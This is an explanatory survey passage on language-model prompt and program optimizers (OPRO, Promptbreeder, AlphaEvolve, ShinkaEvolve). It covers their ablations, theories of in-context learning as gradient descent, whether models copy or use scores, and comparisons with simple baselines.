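Yang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the prompt on GSM8K and on a BIG-Bench Hard task about sports, with three runs of each version. The search worked better with the instructions in ascending order of score than in descending or random order. They suspect that the end of the prompt influences the model most. Removing the scores but keeping the ascending order made the results worse. Jiang and colleagues found almost no benefit from showing scores in their program search, and Promptbreeder, another prompt-evolution system from 2023, is designed to hide them from the model.

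The sampling temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is, and the default of 1.0 worked best. At 0 and 0.5 the model often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps, and at 1.5 and 2.0 it more often ignored the list. For a fixed total number of instructions, generating 8 per step worked better than generating 1, 2, 4 or 16. Larger batches leave fewer chances to learn from feedback, and smaller ones make the search less stable. Including the three training problems was essential, but showing ten didn't help further.

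To test whether iteration helps, the researchers had the model write 50 instructions in one step. The prompt had the usual task examples and request, but the list of past attempts held only the starting instruction and its score. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem," which scored 60.8% on the test problems. After five steps and about 40 instructions, OPRO had found one that scored 76.3%. On the sports task, OPRO reached 84.5% after four steps, while the single batch reached 80.0%. The loop thus did better than repeated sampling with a similar number of instructions. Each task had only one comparison, though, and the smaller difference could be chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model learned from a list of 20 scored instructions or would have done as well with the best one alone.

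The comparison with EvoPrompt has a similar limitation. EvoPrompt, which Guo and colleagues published at about the same time, has a model combine two existing prompts and then mutate the result. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the optimizer, OPRO improved steadily on GSM8K, while both versions of EvoPrompt made the starting instructions worse. On the sports task, one version of EvoPrompt improved more specific starting instructions, but less steadily than OPRO. Yang and colleagues attribute the GSM8K failure mainly to the lack of task examples in EvoPrompt's prompt. Because OPRO had more information about the task as well as a longer history, its better results can't be credited to the history.

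Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, tested the effect of the history separately, on four BIG-Bench Hard tasks with three combinations of optimizer and scorer. Their baseline showed the optimizer only the current prompt and its accuracy. Adding the highest-scoring earlier prompts, much as OPRO does, raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Adding the earlier prompts closest in meaning to the current one raised it by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Chance could account for some of these small gains. Similar prompts seem to help more than high-scoring ones, as one would expect if the model borrows wording from the prompts it is shown.

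Tang and colleagues took their ideas from gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce an error. In their analogy, earlier prompts correspond to momentum, and a limit on how many words may change corresponds to the step size. Tightening that limit during the search added another 1.1 to 1.8 points. The analogy was useful for design, but it doesn't show what the model computes internally.

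### Weaker models as optimizers

*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the experiments with smaller models, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters failed the regression test. In the paper's example, the prompt lists an error of 1,086,508 for the pair (10, 13) and 393,751 for (18, 15). The model's response described an unsuccessful attempt at gradient descent, which the model had not run. It included a request for help finding a better pair but did not propose one.

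On GSM8K, each model served as both optimizer and scorer. The table shows test accuracy with OPRO's instruction, with "Let's think step by step," and with that phrase plus two worked examples.

| Model | OPRO | Phrase alone | Phrase with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 29.81% | 24.26% | 24.87% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 32.13% | 37.52% | 38.13% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 31.24% | 32.75% | 37.15% |
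| Llama 2, 70 billion | 27.98% | 39.35% | 48.67% |
| Gemini Pro | 76.92% | 71.29% | 69.67% |

For both the smallest and the largest Llama, the search ended with "The correlation is present," an instruction unrelated to solving math problems. It helped the small model but hurt the large one. The results also depended heavily on the wording of OPRO's own request. Across four versions of that request, the 13-billion-parameter Llama ended up with instructions that scored between 10.39% and 31.24%.

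Each model also served as its own scorer, so the scores may explain part of the failure. Replacing the scorer with Gemini Pro, while keeping Llama as the optimizer, raised accuracy by about 5 points. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr took this small gain as a sign that the optimizer couldn't make use of a better scorer. The search with Gemini Pro took 21 hours, while testing the standard phrase took 4. The results show that the method needs a capable model. All these models are weak by the standards of late 2026, however, so the results don't show how well a current one would do.

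### Could the model be running an optimization algorithm?

A model could improve on a scored history in at least three ways. It might copy the best or most recent items with small changes. It might extrapolate a trend, as in the step from (8, 5) to (8, 4). Or its internal computation might amount to an optimization algorithm that uses all the data to choose where to look next. Theoretical work supports the last possibility, since in some settings a language model that reads examples can carry out gradient descent without changing its weights.

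The best-understood case comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Their central operation, attention, compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and collects information from each in proportion to how well it matches. Suppose that the prompt contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and that the task is to predict the label of a new input x with a linear rule y = Wx. If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives the prediction

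(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

A simplified attention layer can compute this sum. It measures the match xᵢ · x between the new input and each old one, then adds up the labels, each weighted by its match. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, and η/N = 0.2, the sum is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for the rule y = 2x. The layer's weights stay fixed, and W is only implicit in the calculation.

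Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small networks of this kind on many random regression problems. A single layer learned to match one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that, for linear regression data, such a layer can do no better than that one step. But von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of what happens in full language models, which learn from ordinary text.

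Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bolder claim that ordinary language models implicitly fine-tune themselves when they read examples. They showed that, in a simplified form of attention, reading examples has the same effect as adding a matrix to the weights. They then compared prompting with real fine-tuning on six text-classification tasks, using models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Prompting corrected 86% of the items that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger. This overlap is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because prompting got most items right anyway. On one task, which asks whether a movie review is positive, the smaller model with prompting got 91.8% of the items that fine-tuning had corrected, but it also got 92.7% of all items. Fine-tuning reached only 73.9% accuracy on the same task, so the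 two methods were hardly equivalent.

Dai and colleagues also found that prompting and fine-tuning moved the model's internal activity in similar directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the measurement on untrained networks, which can't learn from examples in a prompt, and got similarity scores about as high. They also pointed out that in fine-tuning, the change to each layer depends on the layers above it, whereas a model reading a prompt passes information only upward. A version of gradient descent with the same restriction resembled prompting more closely, though the similarity stayed low.

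Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that a network that can imitate gradient descent doesn't necessarily do so. The theoretical constructions require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, unlike in real language models. Gradient descent on a batch of examples also gives the same result whatever their order, while language models respond differently when the order changes. OPRO's ablation fits this objection about order, since the same 20 instructions with the same scores worked better in ascending order of score. The objection has less force against forms of gradient descent that take one example at a time, although Shen and colleagues found that order affected these methods and prompting to different degrees.

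*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general result in this area. For a given prompt and query, it derives a change to one layer's weights that would produce the same output without the prompt. These changes, one for each token read, can be written as steps of gradient descent. But the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't distinguish a model that learns from one that doesn't. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of additions to the weights can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen error. They do report that the implicit changes track real fine-tuning in small networks trained on linear functions.

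Even if these theories held for full language models, they would not show that OPRO's model optimizes the score. In these theories, the network reduces its error in predicting labels from inputs. Given a list of instructions and scores, such a network would get better at predicting an instruction's score. OPRO needs a new instruction that scores higher than any on the list. Better predictions would help, but the model would still have to search for an instruction with a high predicted score.

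### Evidence for extrapolation

The regression test remains the clearest sign that models can follow a trend, because GPT-4 found targets well outside the range of its starting pairs. It could not have done this by copying the listed pairs, though small random changes to the best pair could eventually have reached the targets too. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) gives some indirect support. Its system uses a language model to help choose a machine-learning algorithm and its settings. The system did better with a memory that included the path of the search than with only the 20 best trials, as in OPRO. The researchers suggest that the path shows the model how changes in the settings affected the results, like a rough gradient. They acknowledge that it may also just keep the model from returning to regions that have already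 failed.

In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), language models adjusted the settings of machine-learning programs over several rounds. The paper attributes most of the total improvement to the first round, when the model had no trend in past scores to follow and relied on its knowledge of which settings usually work. A simplified version of OPRO that learned only from past scores reached 0.9303 on one task, against 0.9314 for a version that also analyzed training logs. Both scores were close to an apparent ceiling of 0.931, so the task could hardly have shown a large difference. GEPA, a prompt optimizer developed after OPRO, relies on written feedback like this log analysis.

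### Learning from rewards, or copying

Reinforcement-learning researchers have tested more directly whether models use the scores in their prompts. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The model rated its own steps from 0 to 3, and these ratings served as rewards. Each prompt listed all earlier attempts with their rewards. The researchers alternated between asking for something different from every earlier attempt and asking for the best answer based on the highest-scoring ones. After 50 attempts per problem, the model had solved 90% of the problems, compared with 49% for repeated sampling.

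Performance fell when Song and colleagues removed the rewards, and a version that only asked for different answers did much worse. In another test, the model had to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, given only a score for how much of the real text it had matched. Repeated sampling soon stopped improving, but the model with a scored history kept getting better over 200 rounds. This is their best evidence, since the model couldn't have known the abstracts and the program didn't filter out bad attempts. They don't extend their claim to OPRO, which they consider closer to imitating good examples because it shows the model only the highest-scoring attempts.

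Kwon and colleagues found that models kept improving when given inverted or random scores. They also ran a version of the experiment in which every condition used the same five earlier programs. True scores beat all three alternatives (no history, random scores and inverted scores) in only 14 of 360 combinations of task and model. In another 133, the history helped but true scores had no advantage. This test may understate the effect of scores because it counts a tie as no advantage, and ties are likely when a program often passes either all its tests or none.

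When a 9-billion-parameter model was given a list of ten earlier programs, true scores made it slightly more likely to copy the best program and slightly less likely to copy the worst, so the scores did affect its output. But the largest effect of a score on a program's probability was only about 14% of the effect of including the worst program in the list. A program's position mattered more than its score. Moving the best program to the end of the list raised the share of new programs that matched it from 3.0% to 13.2%, while changing its score moved that share by at most 1.4 points. Telling the model to try something different barely reduced copying.

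Earlier programs helped just as much when their lines were shuffled, but programs written for a different task did not help. This suggests the model reused useful pieces of earlier attempts without inferring why they had succeeded or failed.

The two groups disagree most directly about ScienceWorld, a text game where players do school science experiments. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini with a scored history beat other methods by about 20%. Kwon and colleagues, using their smaller model, found about the same improvement without rewards. The difference may come from the models, or from the prompts, since Song and colleagues gave more explicit instructions about when to explore and when to build on success.

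Copying is enough to explain most of OPRO's published prompt-optimization results. OPRO puts its best instruction at the end of the list, where Kwon and colleagues found the most copying. A model that only varied the last few instructions would therefore be varying the best candidates, and the scorer would pick out the improvements. Copying would also explain the benefit of ascending order and the delayed jumps in average score. It explains less well why removing the scores hurt performance. That drop is the best sign in Yang and colleagues' ablations that the model also used the scores.

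## Promptbreeder: evolving prompts without showing the scores

At about the same time as OPRO, another Google DeepMind team built *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), a prompt optimizer that uses numerical scores to choose which prompts survive but doesn't show them to the model. The team had tried showing the scores, but the model copied earlier prompts instead of improving on them.

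### A population of prompts, and of ways to change them

Each candidate in Promptbreeder, called a unit, contains two task-prompts and a mutation-prompt. The task-prompts are instructions for solving a problem. The model is given a question with the first task-prompt and writes out its working, then is given the second and produces a final answer. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting a task-prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." In some experiments, a unit also includes a few worked examples that led to correct answers. The same model, PaLM 2-L, writes the prompts and solves the problems.

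The user supplies only a short description of the problem. To create each of the first task-prompts, the program joins this description to a mutation-prompt and a "thinking style", each picked at random from a prepared list, and the model continues the text. For GSM8K, this produced starting prompts as different as "Draw a diagram representing the problem" and "Do NOT use words to write your answer."

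The population holds 50 units. The program pairs them at random and scores each on 100 questions drawn from the training set. In each pair, a mutated copy of the higher scorer replaces the lower scorer. One generation is 25 such comparisons, and a search typically runs for 20 to 30 generations.

This selection is mild compared with FunSearch's. A contest depends only on which score is higher, and the winner's mutated copy replaces the loser even if the copy is worse than the loser. The random questions also add noise to the scores. If each unit gets its own batch, a prompt that is truly 84% accurate beats one that is 80% accurate only about three times in four. Mild selection helps keep the population varied. Fernando and colleagues wanted variety because an earlier system, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), had stopped improving after about three rounds of selection.

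### What the model sees before it writes

For each mutation, the program picks one of nine operators at random. Six of them differ mainly in how much of the earlier search they put in the model's prompt:

- **Nothing.** The model reads the problem description and the words "A list of 100 hints:", and the program keeps the first hint.
- **One parent.** The model follows the unit's mutation-prompt to rewrite its task-prompt.
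- **An unordered population.** The model continues a numbered list of current task-prompts in random order. The program leaves out any prompt that is nearly identical to one already on the list.
- **A ranked population.** The list is the same, but it runs from the lowest-scoring prompt to the highest.
- **A lineage of past winners.** The model continues a list of the unit's ancestors that were once the best in the population, oldest first, under a heading that says their quality is rising.
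- **A correct worked answer.** The model reads solutions that reached the right answer and guesses what instruction led to them.

Two more operators, called hypermutation operators, change the mutation-prompt before using it. One has the model write a new mutation-prompt from the problem description and a thinking style, and the other has it summarize and improve the existing one. Hypermutation might, for example, turn "Make a variant of the prompt" into "Simplify this instruction by breaking it up into separate sentences", a mutation-prompt that evolved during a GSM8K run. The model then applies the new mutation-prompt to the unit's task-prompt. A mutation-prompt has no score of its own, so it survives only if the task-prompts stored with it win their contests.

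The remaining class of operators moves existing text around. After a mutation, the program has a 10% chance of replacing a task-prompt with one from another unit, favoring units with high scores. It can also swap worked examples in and out.

### The hidden numbers and the false heading

Fernando and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments the model "did not understand" the scores and copied prompts from the list. They also noticed that new prompts tended to resemble the last items, so when the list runs from worst to best, the model imitates the best prompt so far.

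When the ranked list had a truthful heading, the new prompts were too similar to the last one on it, so the researchers described the list falsely. They headed it "A List of Responses in descending order of score", although the scores were ascending. For a list of 12 prompts, they added that number 13 is the best and that it resembles number 12 more than number 1. This contradicts the first part, since the thirteenth item of a descending list should be the worst. The contradiction seemed to make the new prompts more varied. When a search got stuck, the researchers also used other measures to increase variety, such as putting random characters in front of the prompt.

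This is weak evidence about the effect of showing scores to the model. Fernando and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary experiments, and they did not show the model the scores in any of their later ablations. In a footnote, they acknowledge that other researchers had found the opposite, and they leave the question to future work. Even without scores, Promptbreeder's ranked list and lineage both reveal which prompts did better.

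OPRO's search, by contrast, got worse without the scores. The model may explain the difference. Promptbreeder's PaLM 2-L had no training in following instructions, so it continued whatever text it received, and a natural continuation of a list is another item like the last. But Yang and colleagues also tried the untuned PaLM 2-L as OPRO's optimizer and showed it the scores. It found the instruction "Break this down", which reached 79.9% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 80.2% from the instruction-tuned version. The scores evidently didn't reduce the model to useless copying, though the run doesn't prove that it used them.

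The wording of the prompt may matter more. OPRO's prompt includes training problems and an instruction to write something new and better, whereas the prompts for Promptbreeder's list operators contain no problems and mostly call for another item. But the explicit instruction can't be the whole explanation, because such an instruction barely reduced copying in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments support Fernando and colleagues' observation about the influence of the last item.

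Copying also does more damage in Promptbreeder than in OPRO. In OPRO, a few near-copies do little more than waste some evaluations. Promptbreeder stores every new unit, so copies of the best unit could soon fill the population. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, whereas Fernando and colleagues were concerned with variety. Showing the scores could plausibly raise the average quality of new prompts while reducing their variety, in which case both teams would be right about their own systems.

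In one case the model copied the heading itself. On a task that asked for the first letter of a word, the best unit's first task-prompt was the false statement about descending order, including the claim that number 13 is the best. The unit still scored 100%, presumably because of its worked examples. Fernando and colleagues say that when units carry such examples, the task-prompts matter less and often drift into nonsense.

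### How often each operator helped

An appendix reports how often each operator produced a child that scored higher than its parent on GSM8K:

| Operator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hypermutation, new mutation-prompt from scratch | 42% |
| Lineage of past winners | 26% |
| Hypermutation, improved mutation-prompt | 23% |
| Ranked population | 12.7% |
| Direct mutation (no parent or one parent) | 12% |
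| Unordered population | 10.7% |
| Correct worked answer | 6.3% |

Comparing the ranked and unordered lists is the closest the paper comes to testing whether information about quality helps the model. They differ by two percentage points. Runs generally lasted 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations, which would give each of the nine operators only about 110 to 220 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. The false heading also confounds the comparison, because only the ranked list has it.

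The lineage operator, whose heading is accurate, did much better. Fernando and colleagues included it in the hope that a series of improving prompts would give the model a direction to follow, and the 26% might mean that it did. But noise makes this hard to judge. If every score comes from a fresh batch of 100 questions, an exact copy of a prompt will outscore the original nearly half the time. If the original has just beaten an equally good rival, its score was probably lucky, and a copy will beat it about a third of the time. Close copies of past winners could therefore reach 26% without any improvement. By the same reasoning, operators that make bigger changes will tend to have lower rates, even if they occasionally find something much better.

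The most successful mutation-prompts in a GSM8K run weaken the case that the 42% for hypermutation shows the system learning to improve its own method of improvement. The best, with a success rate of 24%, is the fixed text that drives one of the hypermutation operators, a request written by the researchers to summarize and improve an instruction. Another, at 16%, matches an entry on the starting list almost word for word. The best one that seems to be new, at 18%, is a request to break an instruction into separate sentences. Hypermutation may have helped mainly by supplying fresh wording.

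### Results and ablations

With PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for OPRO's "deep breath" instruction. The two searches used similar amounts of computation. A full OPRO run needs about 416,000 answers from its scorer. Promptbreeder scored 1,000 to 2,000 units on 100 problems each, with two model calls per problem, or 200,000 to 400,000 calls in total. But the 80.2% comes from OPRO's own experiments, and a comparison of one best prompt from each system is weak evidence of which search is more reliable.

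The winning prompt was "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, with nothing in the second slot. Another winning unit, for simple addition and subtraction problems, had "You know what's cool? A million dollars." as its second prompt. On a test of everyday common sense, the problem description wrongly called the questions math problems and the evolved prompts repeated the mistake, but the system still reached 85.4%. If prompts affect accuracy this arbitrarily, a model can infer little from a history of scored prompts, and a search has to rely more on trying many variants.

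For ETHOS, a hate speech dataset, Promptbreeder also evolved two long prompts that classified 89% of texts correctly, compared with 80% for the hand-written instruction "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". Here the evolved prompts make sense, since they define hate speech, list criteria and warn that context matters.

In small runs with 10 units and 200 evaluations, Fernando and colleagues removed four parts of the system one at a time: the operator that uses correct worked answers, hypermutation, the varied starting task-prompts, and the randomly chosen starting mutation-prompts. Each removal hurt performance on every dataset, except that the search did better on GSM8K without the randomly chosen mutation-prompts. The varied starting task-prompts helped most on all the datasets, so much of the benefit came from the model's first rephrasings of the problem, before any selection.

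Promptbreeder also reports a run on ETHOS with the uninformative description "Solve the Problem". The complete system still reached 81.6%, but only 64.6% without the operator that uses correct worked answers. This operator had the lowest success rate on GSM8K, where the description already explained the task, but on ETHOS a worked answer could reveal what the task was. This fits OPRO's result that training problems in the prompt were essential. In both systems, information about the task seems to have helped more reliably than information about earlier scores.

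### Later comparisons

The accuracies from 2023 are now of historical interest. In *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B got about 83% on a sample of GSM8K problems using prompts from several simple optimizers, including one that ignores all earlier attempts.

Later researchers have mostly found Promptbreeder slow and no better than its rivals. In *DelvePO*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared prompt optimizers on seven language tasks with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Promptbreeder averaged 51.2, APE 61.3 and EvoPrompt 65.6. Zero-shot step-by-step prompting, which needs no search, averaged 56.7. They ran the other optimizers three times but Promptbreeder only once because it took so long.

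A second comparison put Promptbreeder level with OPRO but at a much higher price. Liang, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested both on six tasks. The last two columns give the average cost of a search:

| Model | Promptbreeder accuracy | OPRO accuracy | Promptbreeder cost | OPRO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 56.8% | $10.44 | $1.81 |
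| GPT-4o-mini | 52.1% | 53.6% | $6.28 | $0.81 |

Using a stronger model as the mutation operator didn't reliably help. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-5-Chat write the prompts for GPT-4o-mini, Promptbreeder's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 80.5% on one set of math problems and fell from 46.6% to 36.3% on another. In both papers, the researchers were promoting their own new method and had little reason to tune Promptbreeder carefully.

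The study by Lin and colleagues at Meta also introduces a new method, but it is the most useful of the three for judging whether showing the scores helps. They ran each optimizer 30 times on each of ten tasks, with only 30 scored prompts per run, and calculated how often its best prompt matched or beat the other optimizers' best prompts. The average was 0.58 for OPRO, which includes the scored history in its prompt, and 0.56 for an APE-style optimizer that writes new prompts from the task description alone, so the scored history made little difference overall. Promptbreeder came last with 0.40, but this was a much-reduced version with three fixed mutation instructions, a way of combining two parents and no hypermutation. It also had 30 evaluations instead of more than a thousand, which is hardly enough for a population to evolve. Even so, it tied for the best average on GSM8K and had the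 best average on one other task.

Newer comparisons often leave out Promptbreeder. *PrefPO* (2026), for example, compares its own optimizer with three others, including GEPA but not Promptbreeder. No optimizer did best on all nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and PrefPO's average of 87.5% was only half a percentage point above GEPA's.

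## AlphaEvolve and the simple baselines that rival it

FunSearch evolves one short function, and its prompt contains little more than two earlier versions of that function. AlphaEvolve, its successor at Google DeepMind, can rewrite hundreds of lines of code and gives a stronger model much more context. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported new mathematical results and savings in Google's data centers. Within a year, other researchers had matched some of the mathematical results with searches that omit most of AlphaEvolve's components.

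### What the model reads and writes

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a working program and an evaluator, and marks the parts of the program that may change. The rest stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton. The marked parts can cover an entire file in any programming language, and the starting version can be crude. An evaluation may take hours on many processors, whereas FunSearch's evaluations had to finish within 20 minutes on a single processor.

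At each step, AlphaEvolve draws a parent and several other programs from a database that combines FunSearch's islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. It builds a prompt from:

- the other programs, with their scores
- the parent, with its scores and often the output from running it
- any background the user wants to add, such as equations, advice or a research paper
- a request for an improvement, with rules for writing it down

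The model answers with a diff, in which each edit quotes some lines of the parent exactly and gives their replacements. In one illustrative example, the parent trains a small image classifier and has an average score of 0.624, and the prompt also shows an earlier program that scored 0.513. The model's response includes a comment that a larger network would learn more, replaces the network's three blocks with six, and changes the training algorithm. AlphaEvolve then applies the edits, runs the evaluator and stores the child.

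AlphaEvolve also evolves some of the prompt's text, much as Promptbreeder evolves its mutation-prompts. In a separate step, a model suggests instructions and context for the main prompt, and AlphaEvolve keeps these suggestions in their own database. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can also return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores often improves the main one, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples.

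AlphaEvolve gets its edits from two models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro. It needs only thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch, and it does better with better models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

On mathematical problems, the evolved program usually searches for an answer instead of writing one out directly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) call this standard set-up search mode in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. The evaluator gives each program the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it, then scores the program by the best construction it finds. One slow call to a language model can thus start a fast search through millions of constructions. Progress accumulates both in the programs the model reads and in the construction each new program starts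 from.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster method for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 scalar multiplications with the school method and 49 with a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for real and complex numbers. This was the first improvement in 56 years among such methods that also extend to larger matrices. In all, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes. It did this by evolving programs that search for multiplication methods. The evaluator scored each program by the fewest multiplications it reached and by how many of its random starts reached that number. One evolved program differs from its starting version in its training algorithm, starting values, measure of error and much else, changes that took 15 mutations.

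On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

### Ablations, parallel runs and cheaper models

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. They ran each version three times. One version had no evolution, so the model received the same starting program every time, and another left out the background information. On matrix multiplication, they also tried evolving only the measure of error, switching off the evolution of prompt text, and using a single small model. Every change made the results clearly worse.

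Comparing AlphaEvolve with a version without evolution shows, as FunSearch's ablation did, that the whole loop beats repeated sampling, but it doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of the scored history. The finding that background information helps is new, since FunSearch's prompts contained almost none.

Georgiev and colleagues tested how parallel computing affects AlphaEvolve's search on the first autocorrelation inequality, a problem about convolutions. They used between 2 and 20 threads, each making its own model calls. With 20 threads, the search beat the previous record much sooner but needed more model calls in total. If the calls were independent samples, the total would not depend on how many ran at once. The extra calls therefore suggest that a call is more useful when it can build on the results of earlier ones, although the measurements are noisy.

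On the same problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per token read and 30 times less per token written. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If its prompts and answers were about as long, it reached the same result for only 7% to 13% of the cost. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included cheap ones, which they attribute to the variety that a weaker model adds.

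### ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines

Outside researchers can't rerun AlphaEvolve because Google has not released its code. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system from Sakana AI that has the same general design but is built to need far fewer samples. One of its rules for choosing parents multiplies a term that rises with a program's score by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of children the program already has, so the rule favors good programs that the search has seldom used. Before running a new program, ShinkaEvolve compares its code with the stored programs, and if the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. The system also learns which of several language models produce the largest improvements and calls those more often. A model periodically summarizes what has worked, and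 later prompts include the summary.

ShinkaEvolve's main demonstration was packing 26 circles into a square of side 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 with only 150 programs.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether such machinery is necessary. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling repeatedly generates programs from the same prompt. Sequential conditioned sampling begins with 20 programs generated from that prompt. To write each program of the next generation, it picks three programs at random, regardless of score, from those in the previous generation that ran successfully, and adds them to the prompt with their scores. After ten generations, it starts over from the original prompt.

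The test used nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and allowed each method $20 of model calls per problem. All methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same plain description of each problem. ShinkaEvolve's developer Robert Lange helped with its runs, and Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of its settings because the defaults were not competitive.

| Problem (better direction) | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
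|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
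| Ratio of distances (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many of their calls can run at the same time.

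With ties counted separately, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Both wins came on problems where every $20 search fell short of the earlier record. On the kissing number problem, for example, independent sampling reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, but the earlier record was 592. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve each improved on the earlier record for four problems, and independent sampling did so for two. On this evidence, sequential sampling is about as good as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling is somewhat weaker.

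Results from other fields vary. On ten programming-contest problems, where each method wrote 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with AIDE, a specialized system. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE on six and independent sampling on two. The model's first programs for these competitions almost never ran, so both baselines had to include a step where the model repairs its program using the error messages.

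The code for sequential sampling doesn't select programs by score, but the language model might, by building on the best program in its prompt. Suppose that all 20 programs in a generation run successfully and 2 of them contain a useful idea. A prompt with three random programs then has a 28% chance of including the idea. If the model always built on the best program it was shown, which would amount to tournament selection, about 28% of the next generation would have the idea, and about two-thirds of the generation after that. If the model built on one of the three at random, the share would stay near 10%. Repeating the experiment with the scores hidden would help distinguish the two cases, though a capable model might still recognize the best program from its code.

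### Hints and the choice of search space

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as the best known value, advice to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and the names of numerical routines that can optimize the radii. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a plain description. It reached 2.63598 in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them. If the hints had no effect, four successes in six runs would be split this way 20% of the time, so the experiment by itself is only weak evidence that the hints help.

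Georgiev and colleagues report a more striking case, involving Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. In a plane with q² points, where q is a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it, without saying how, that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later found sets that left out the full number. The researchers also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

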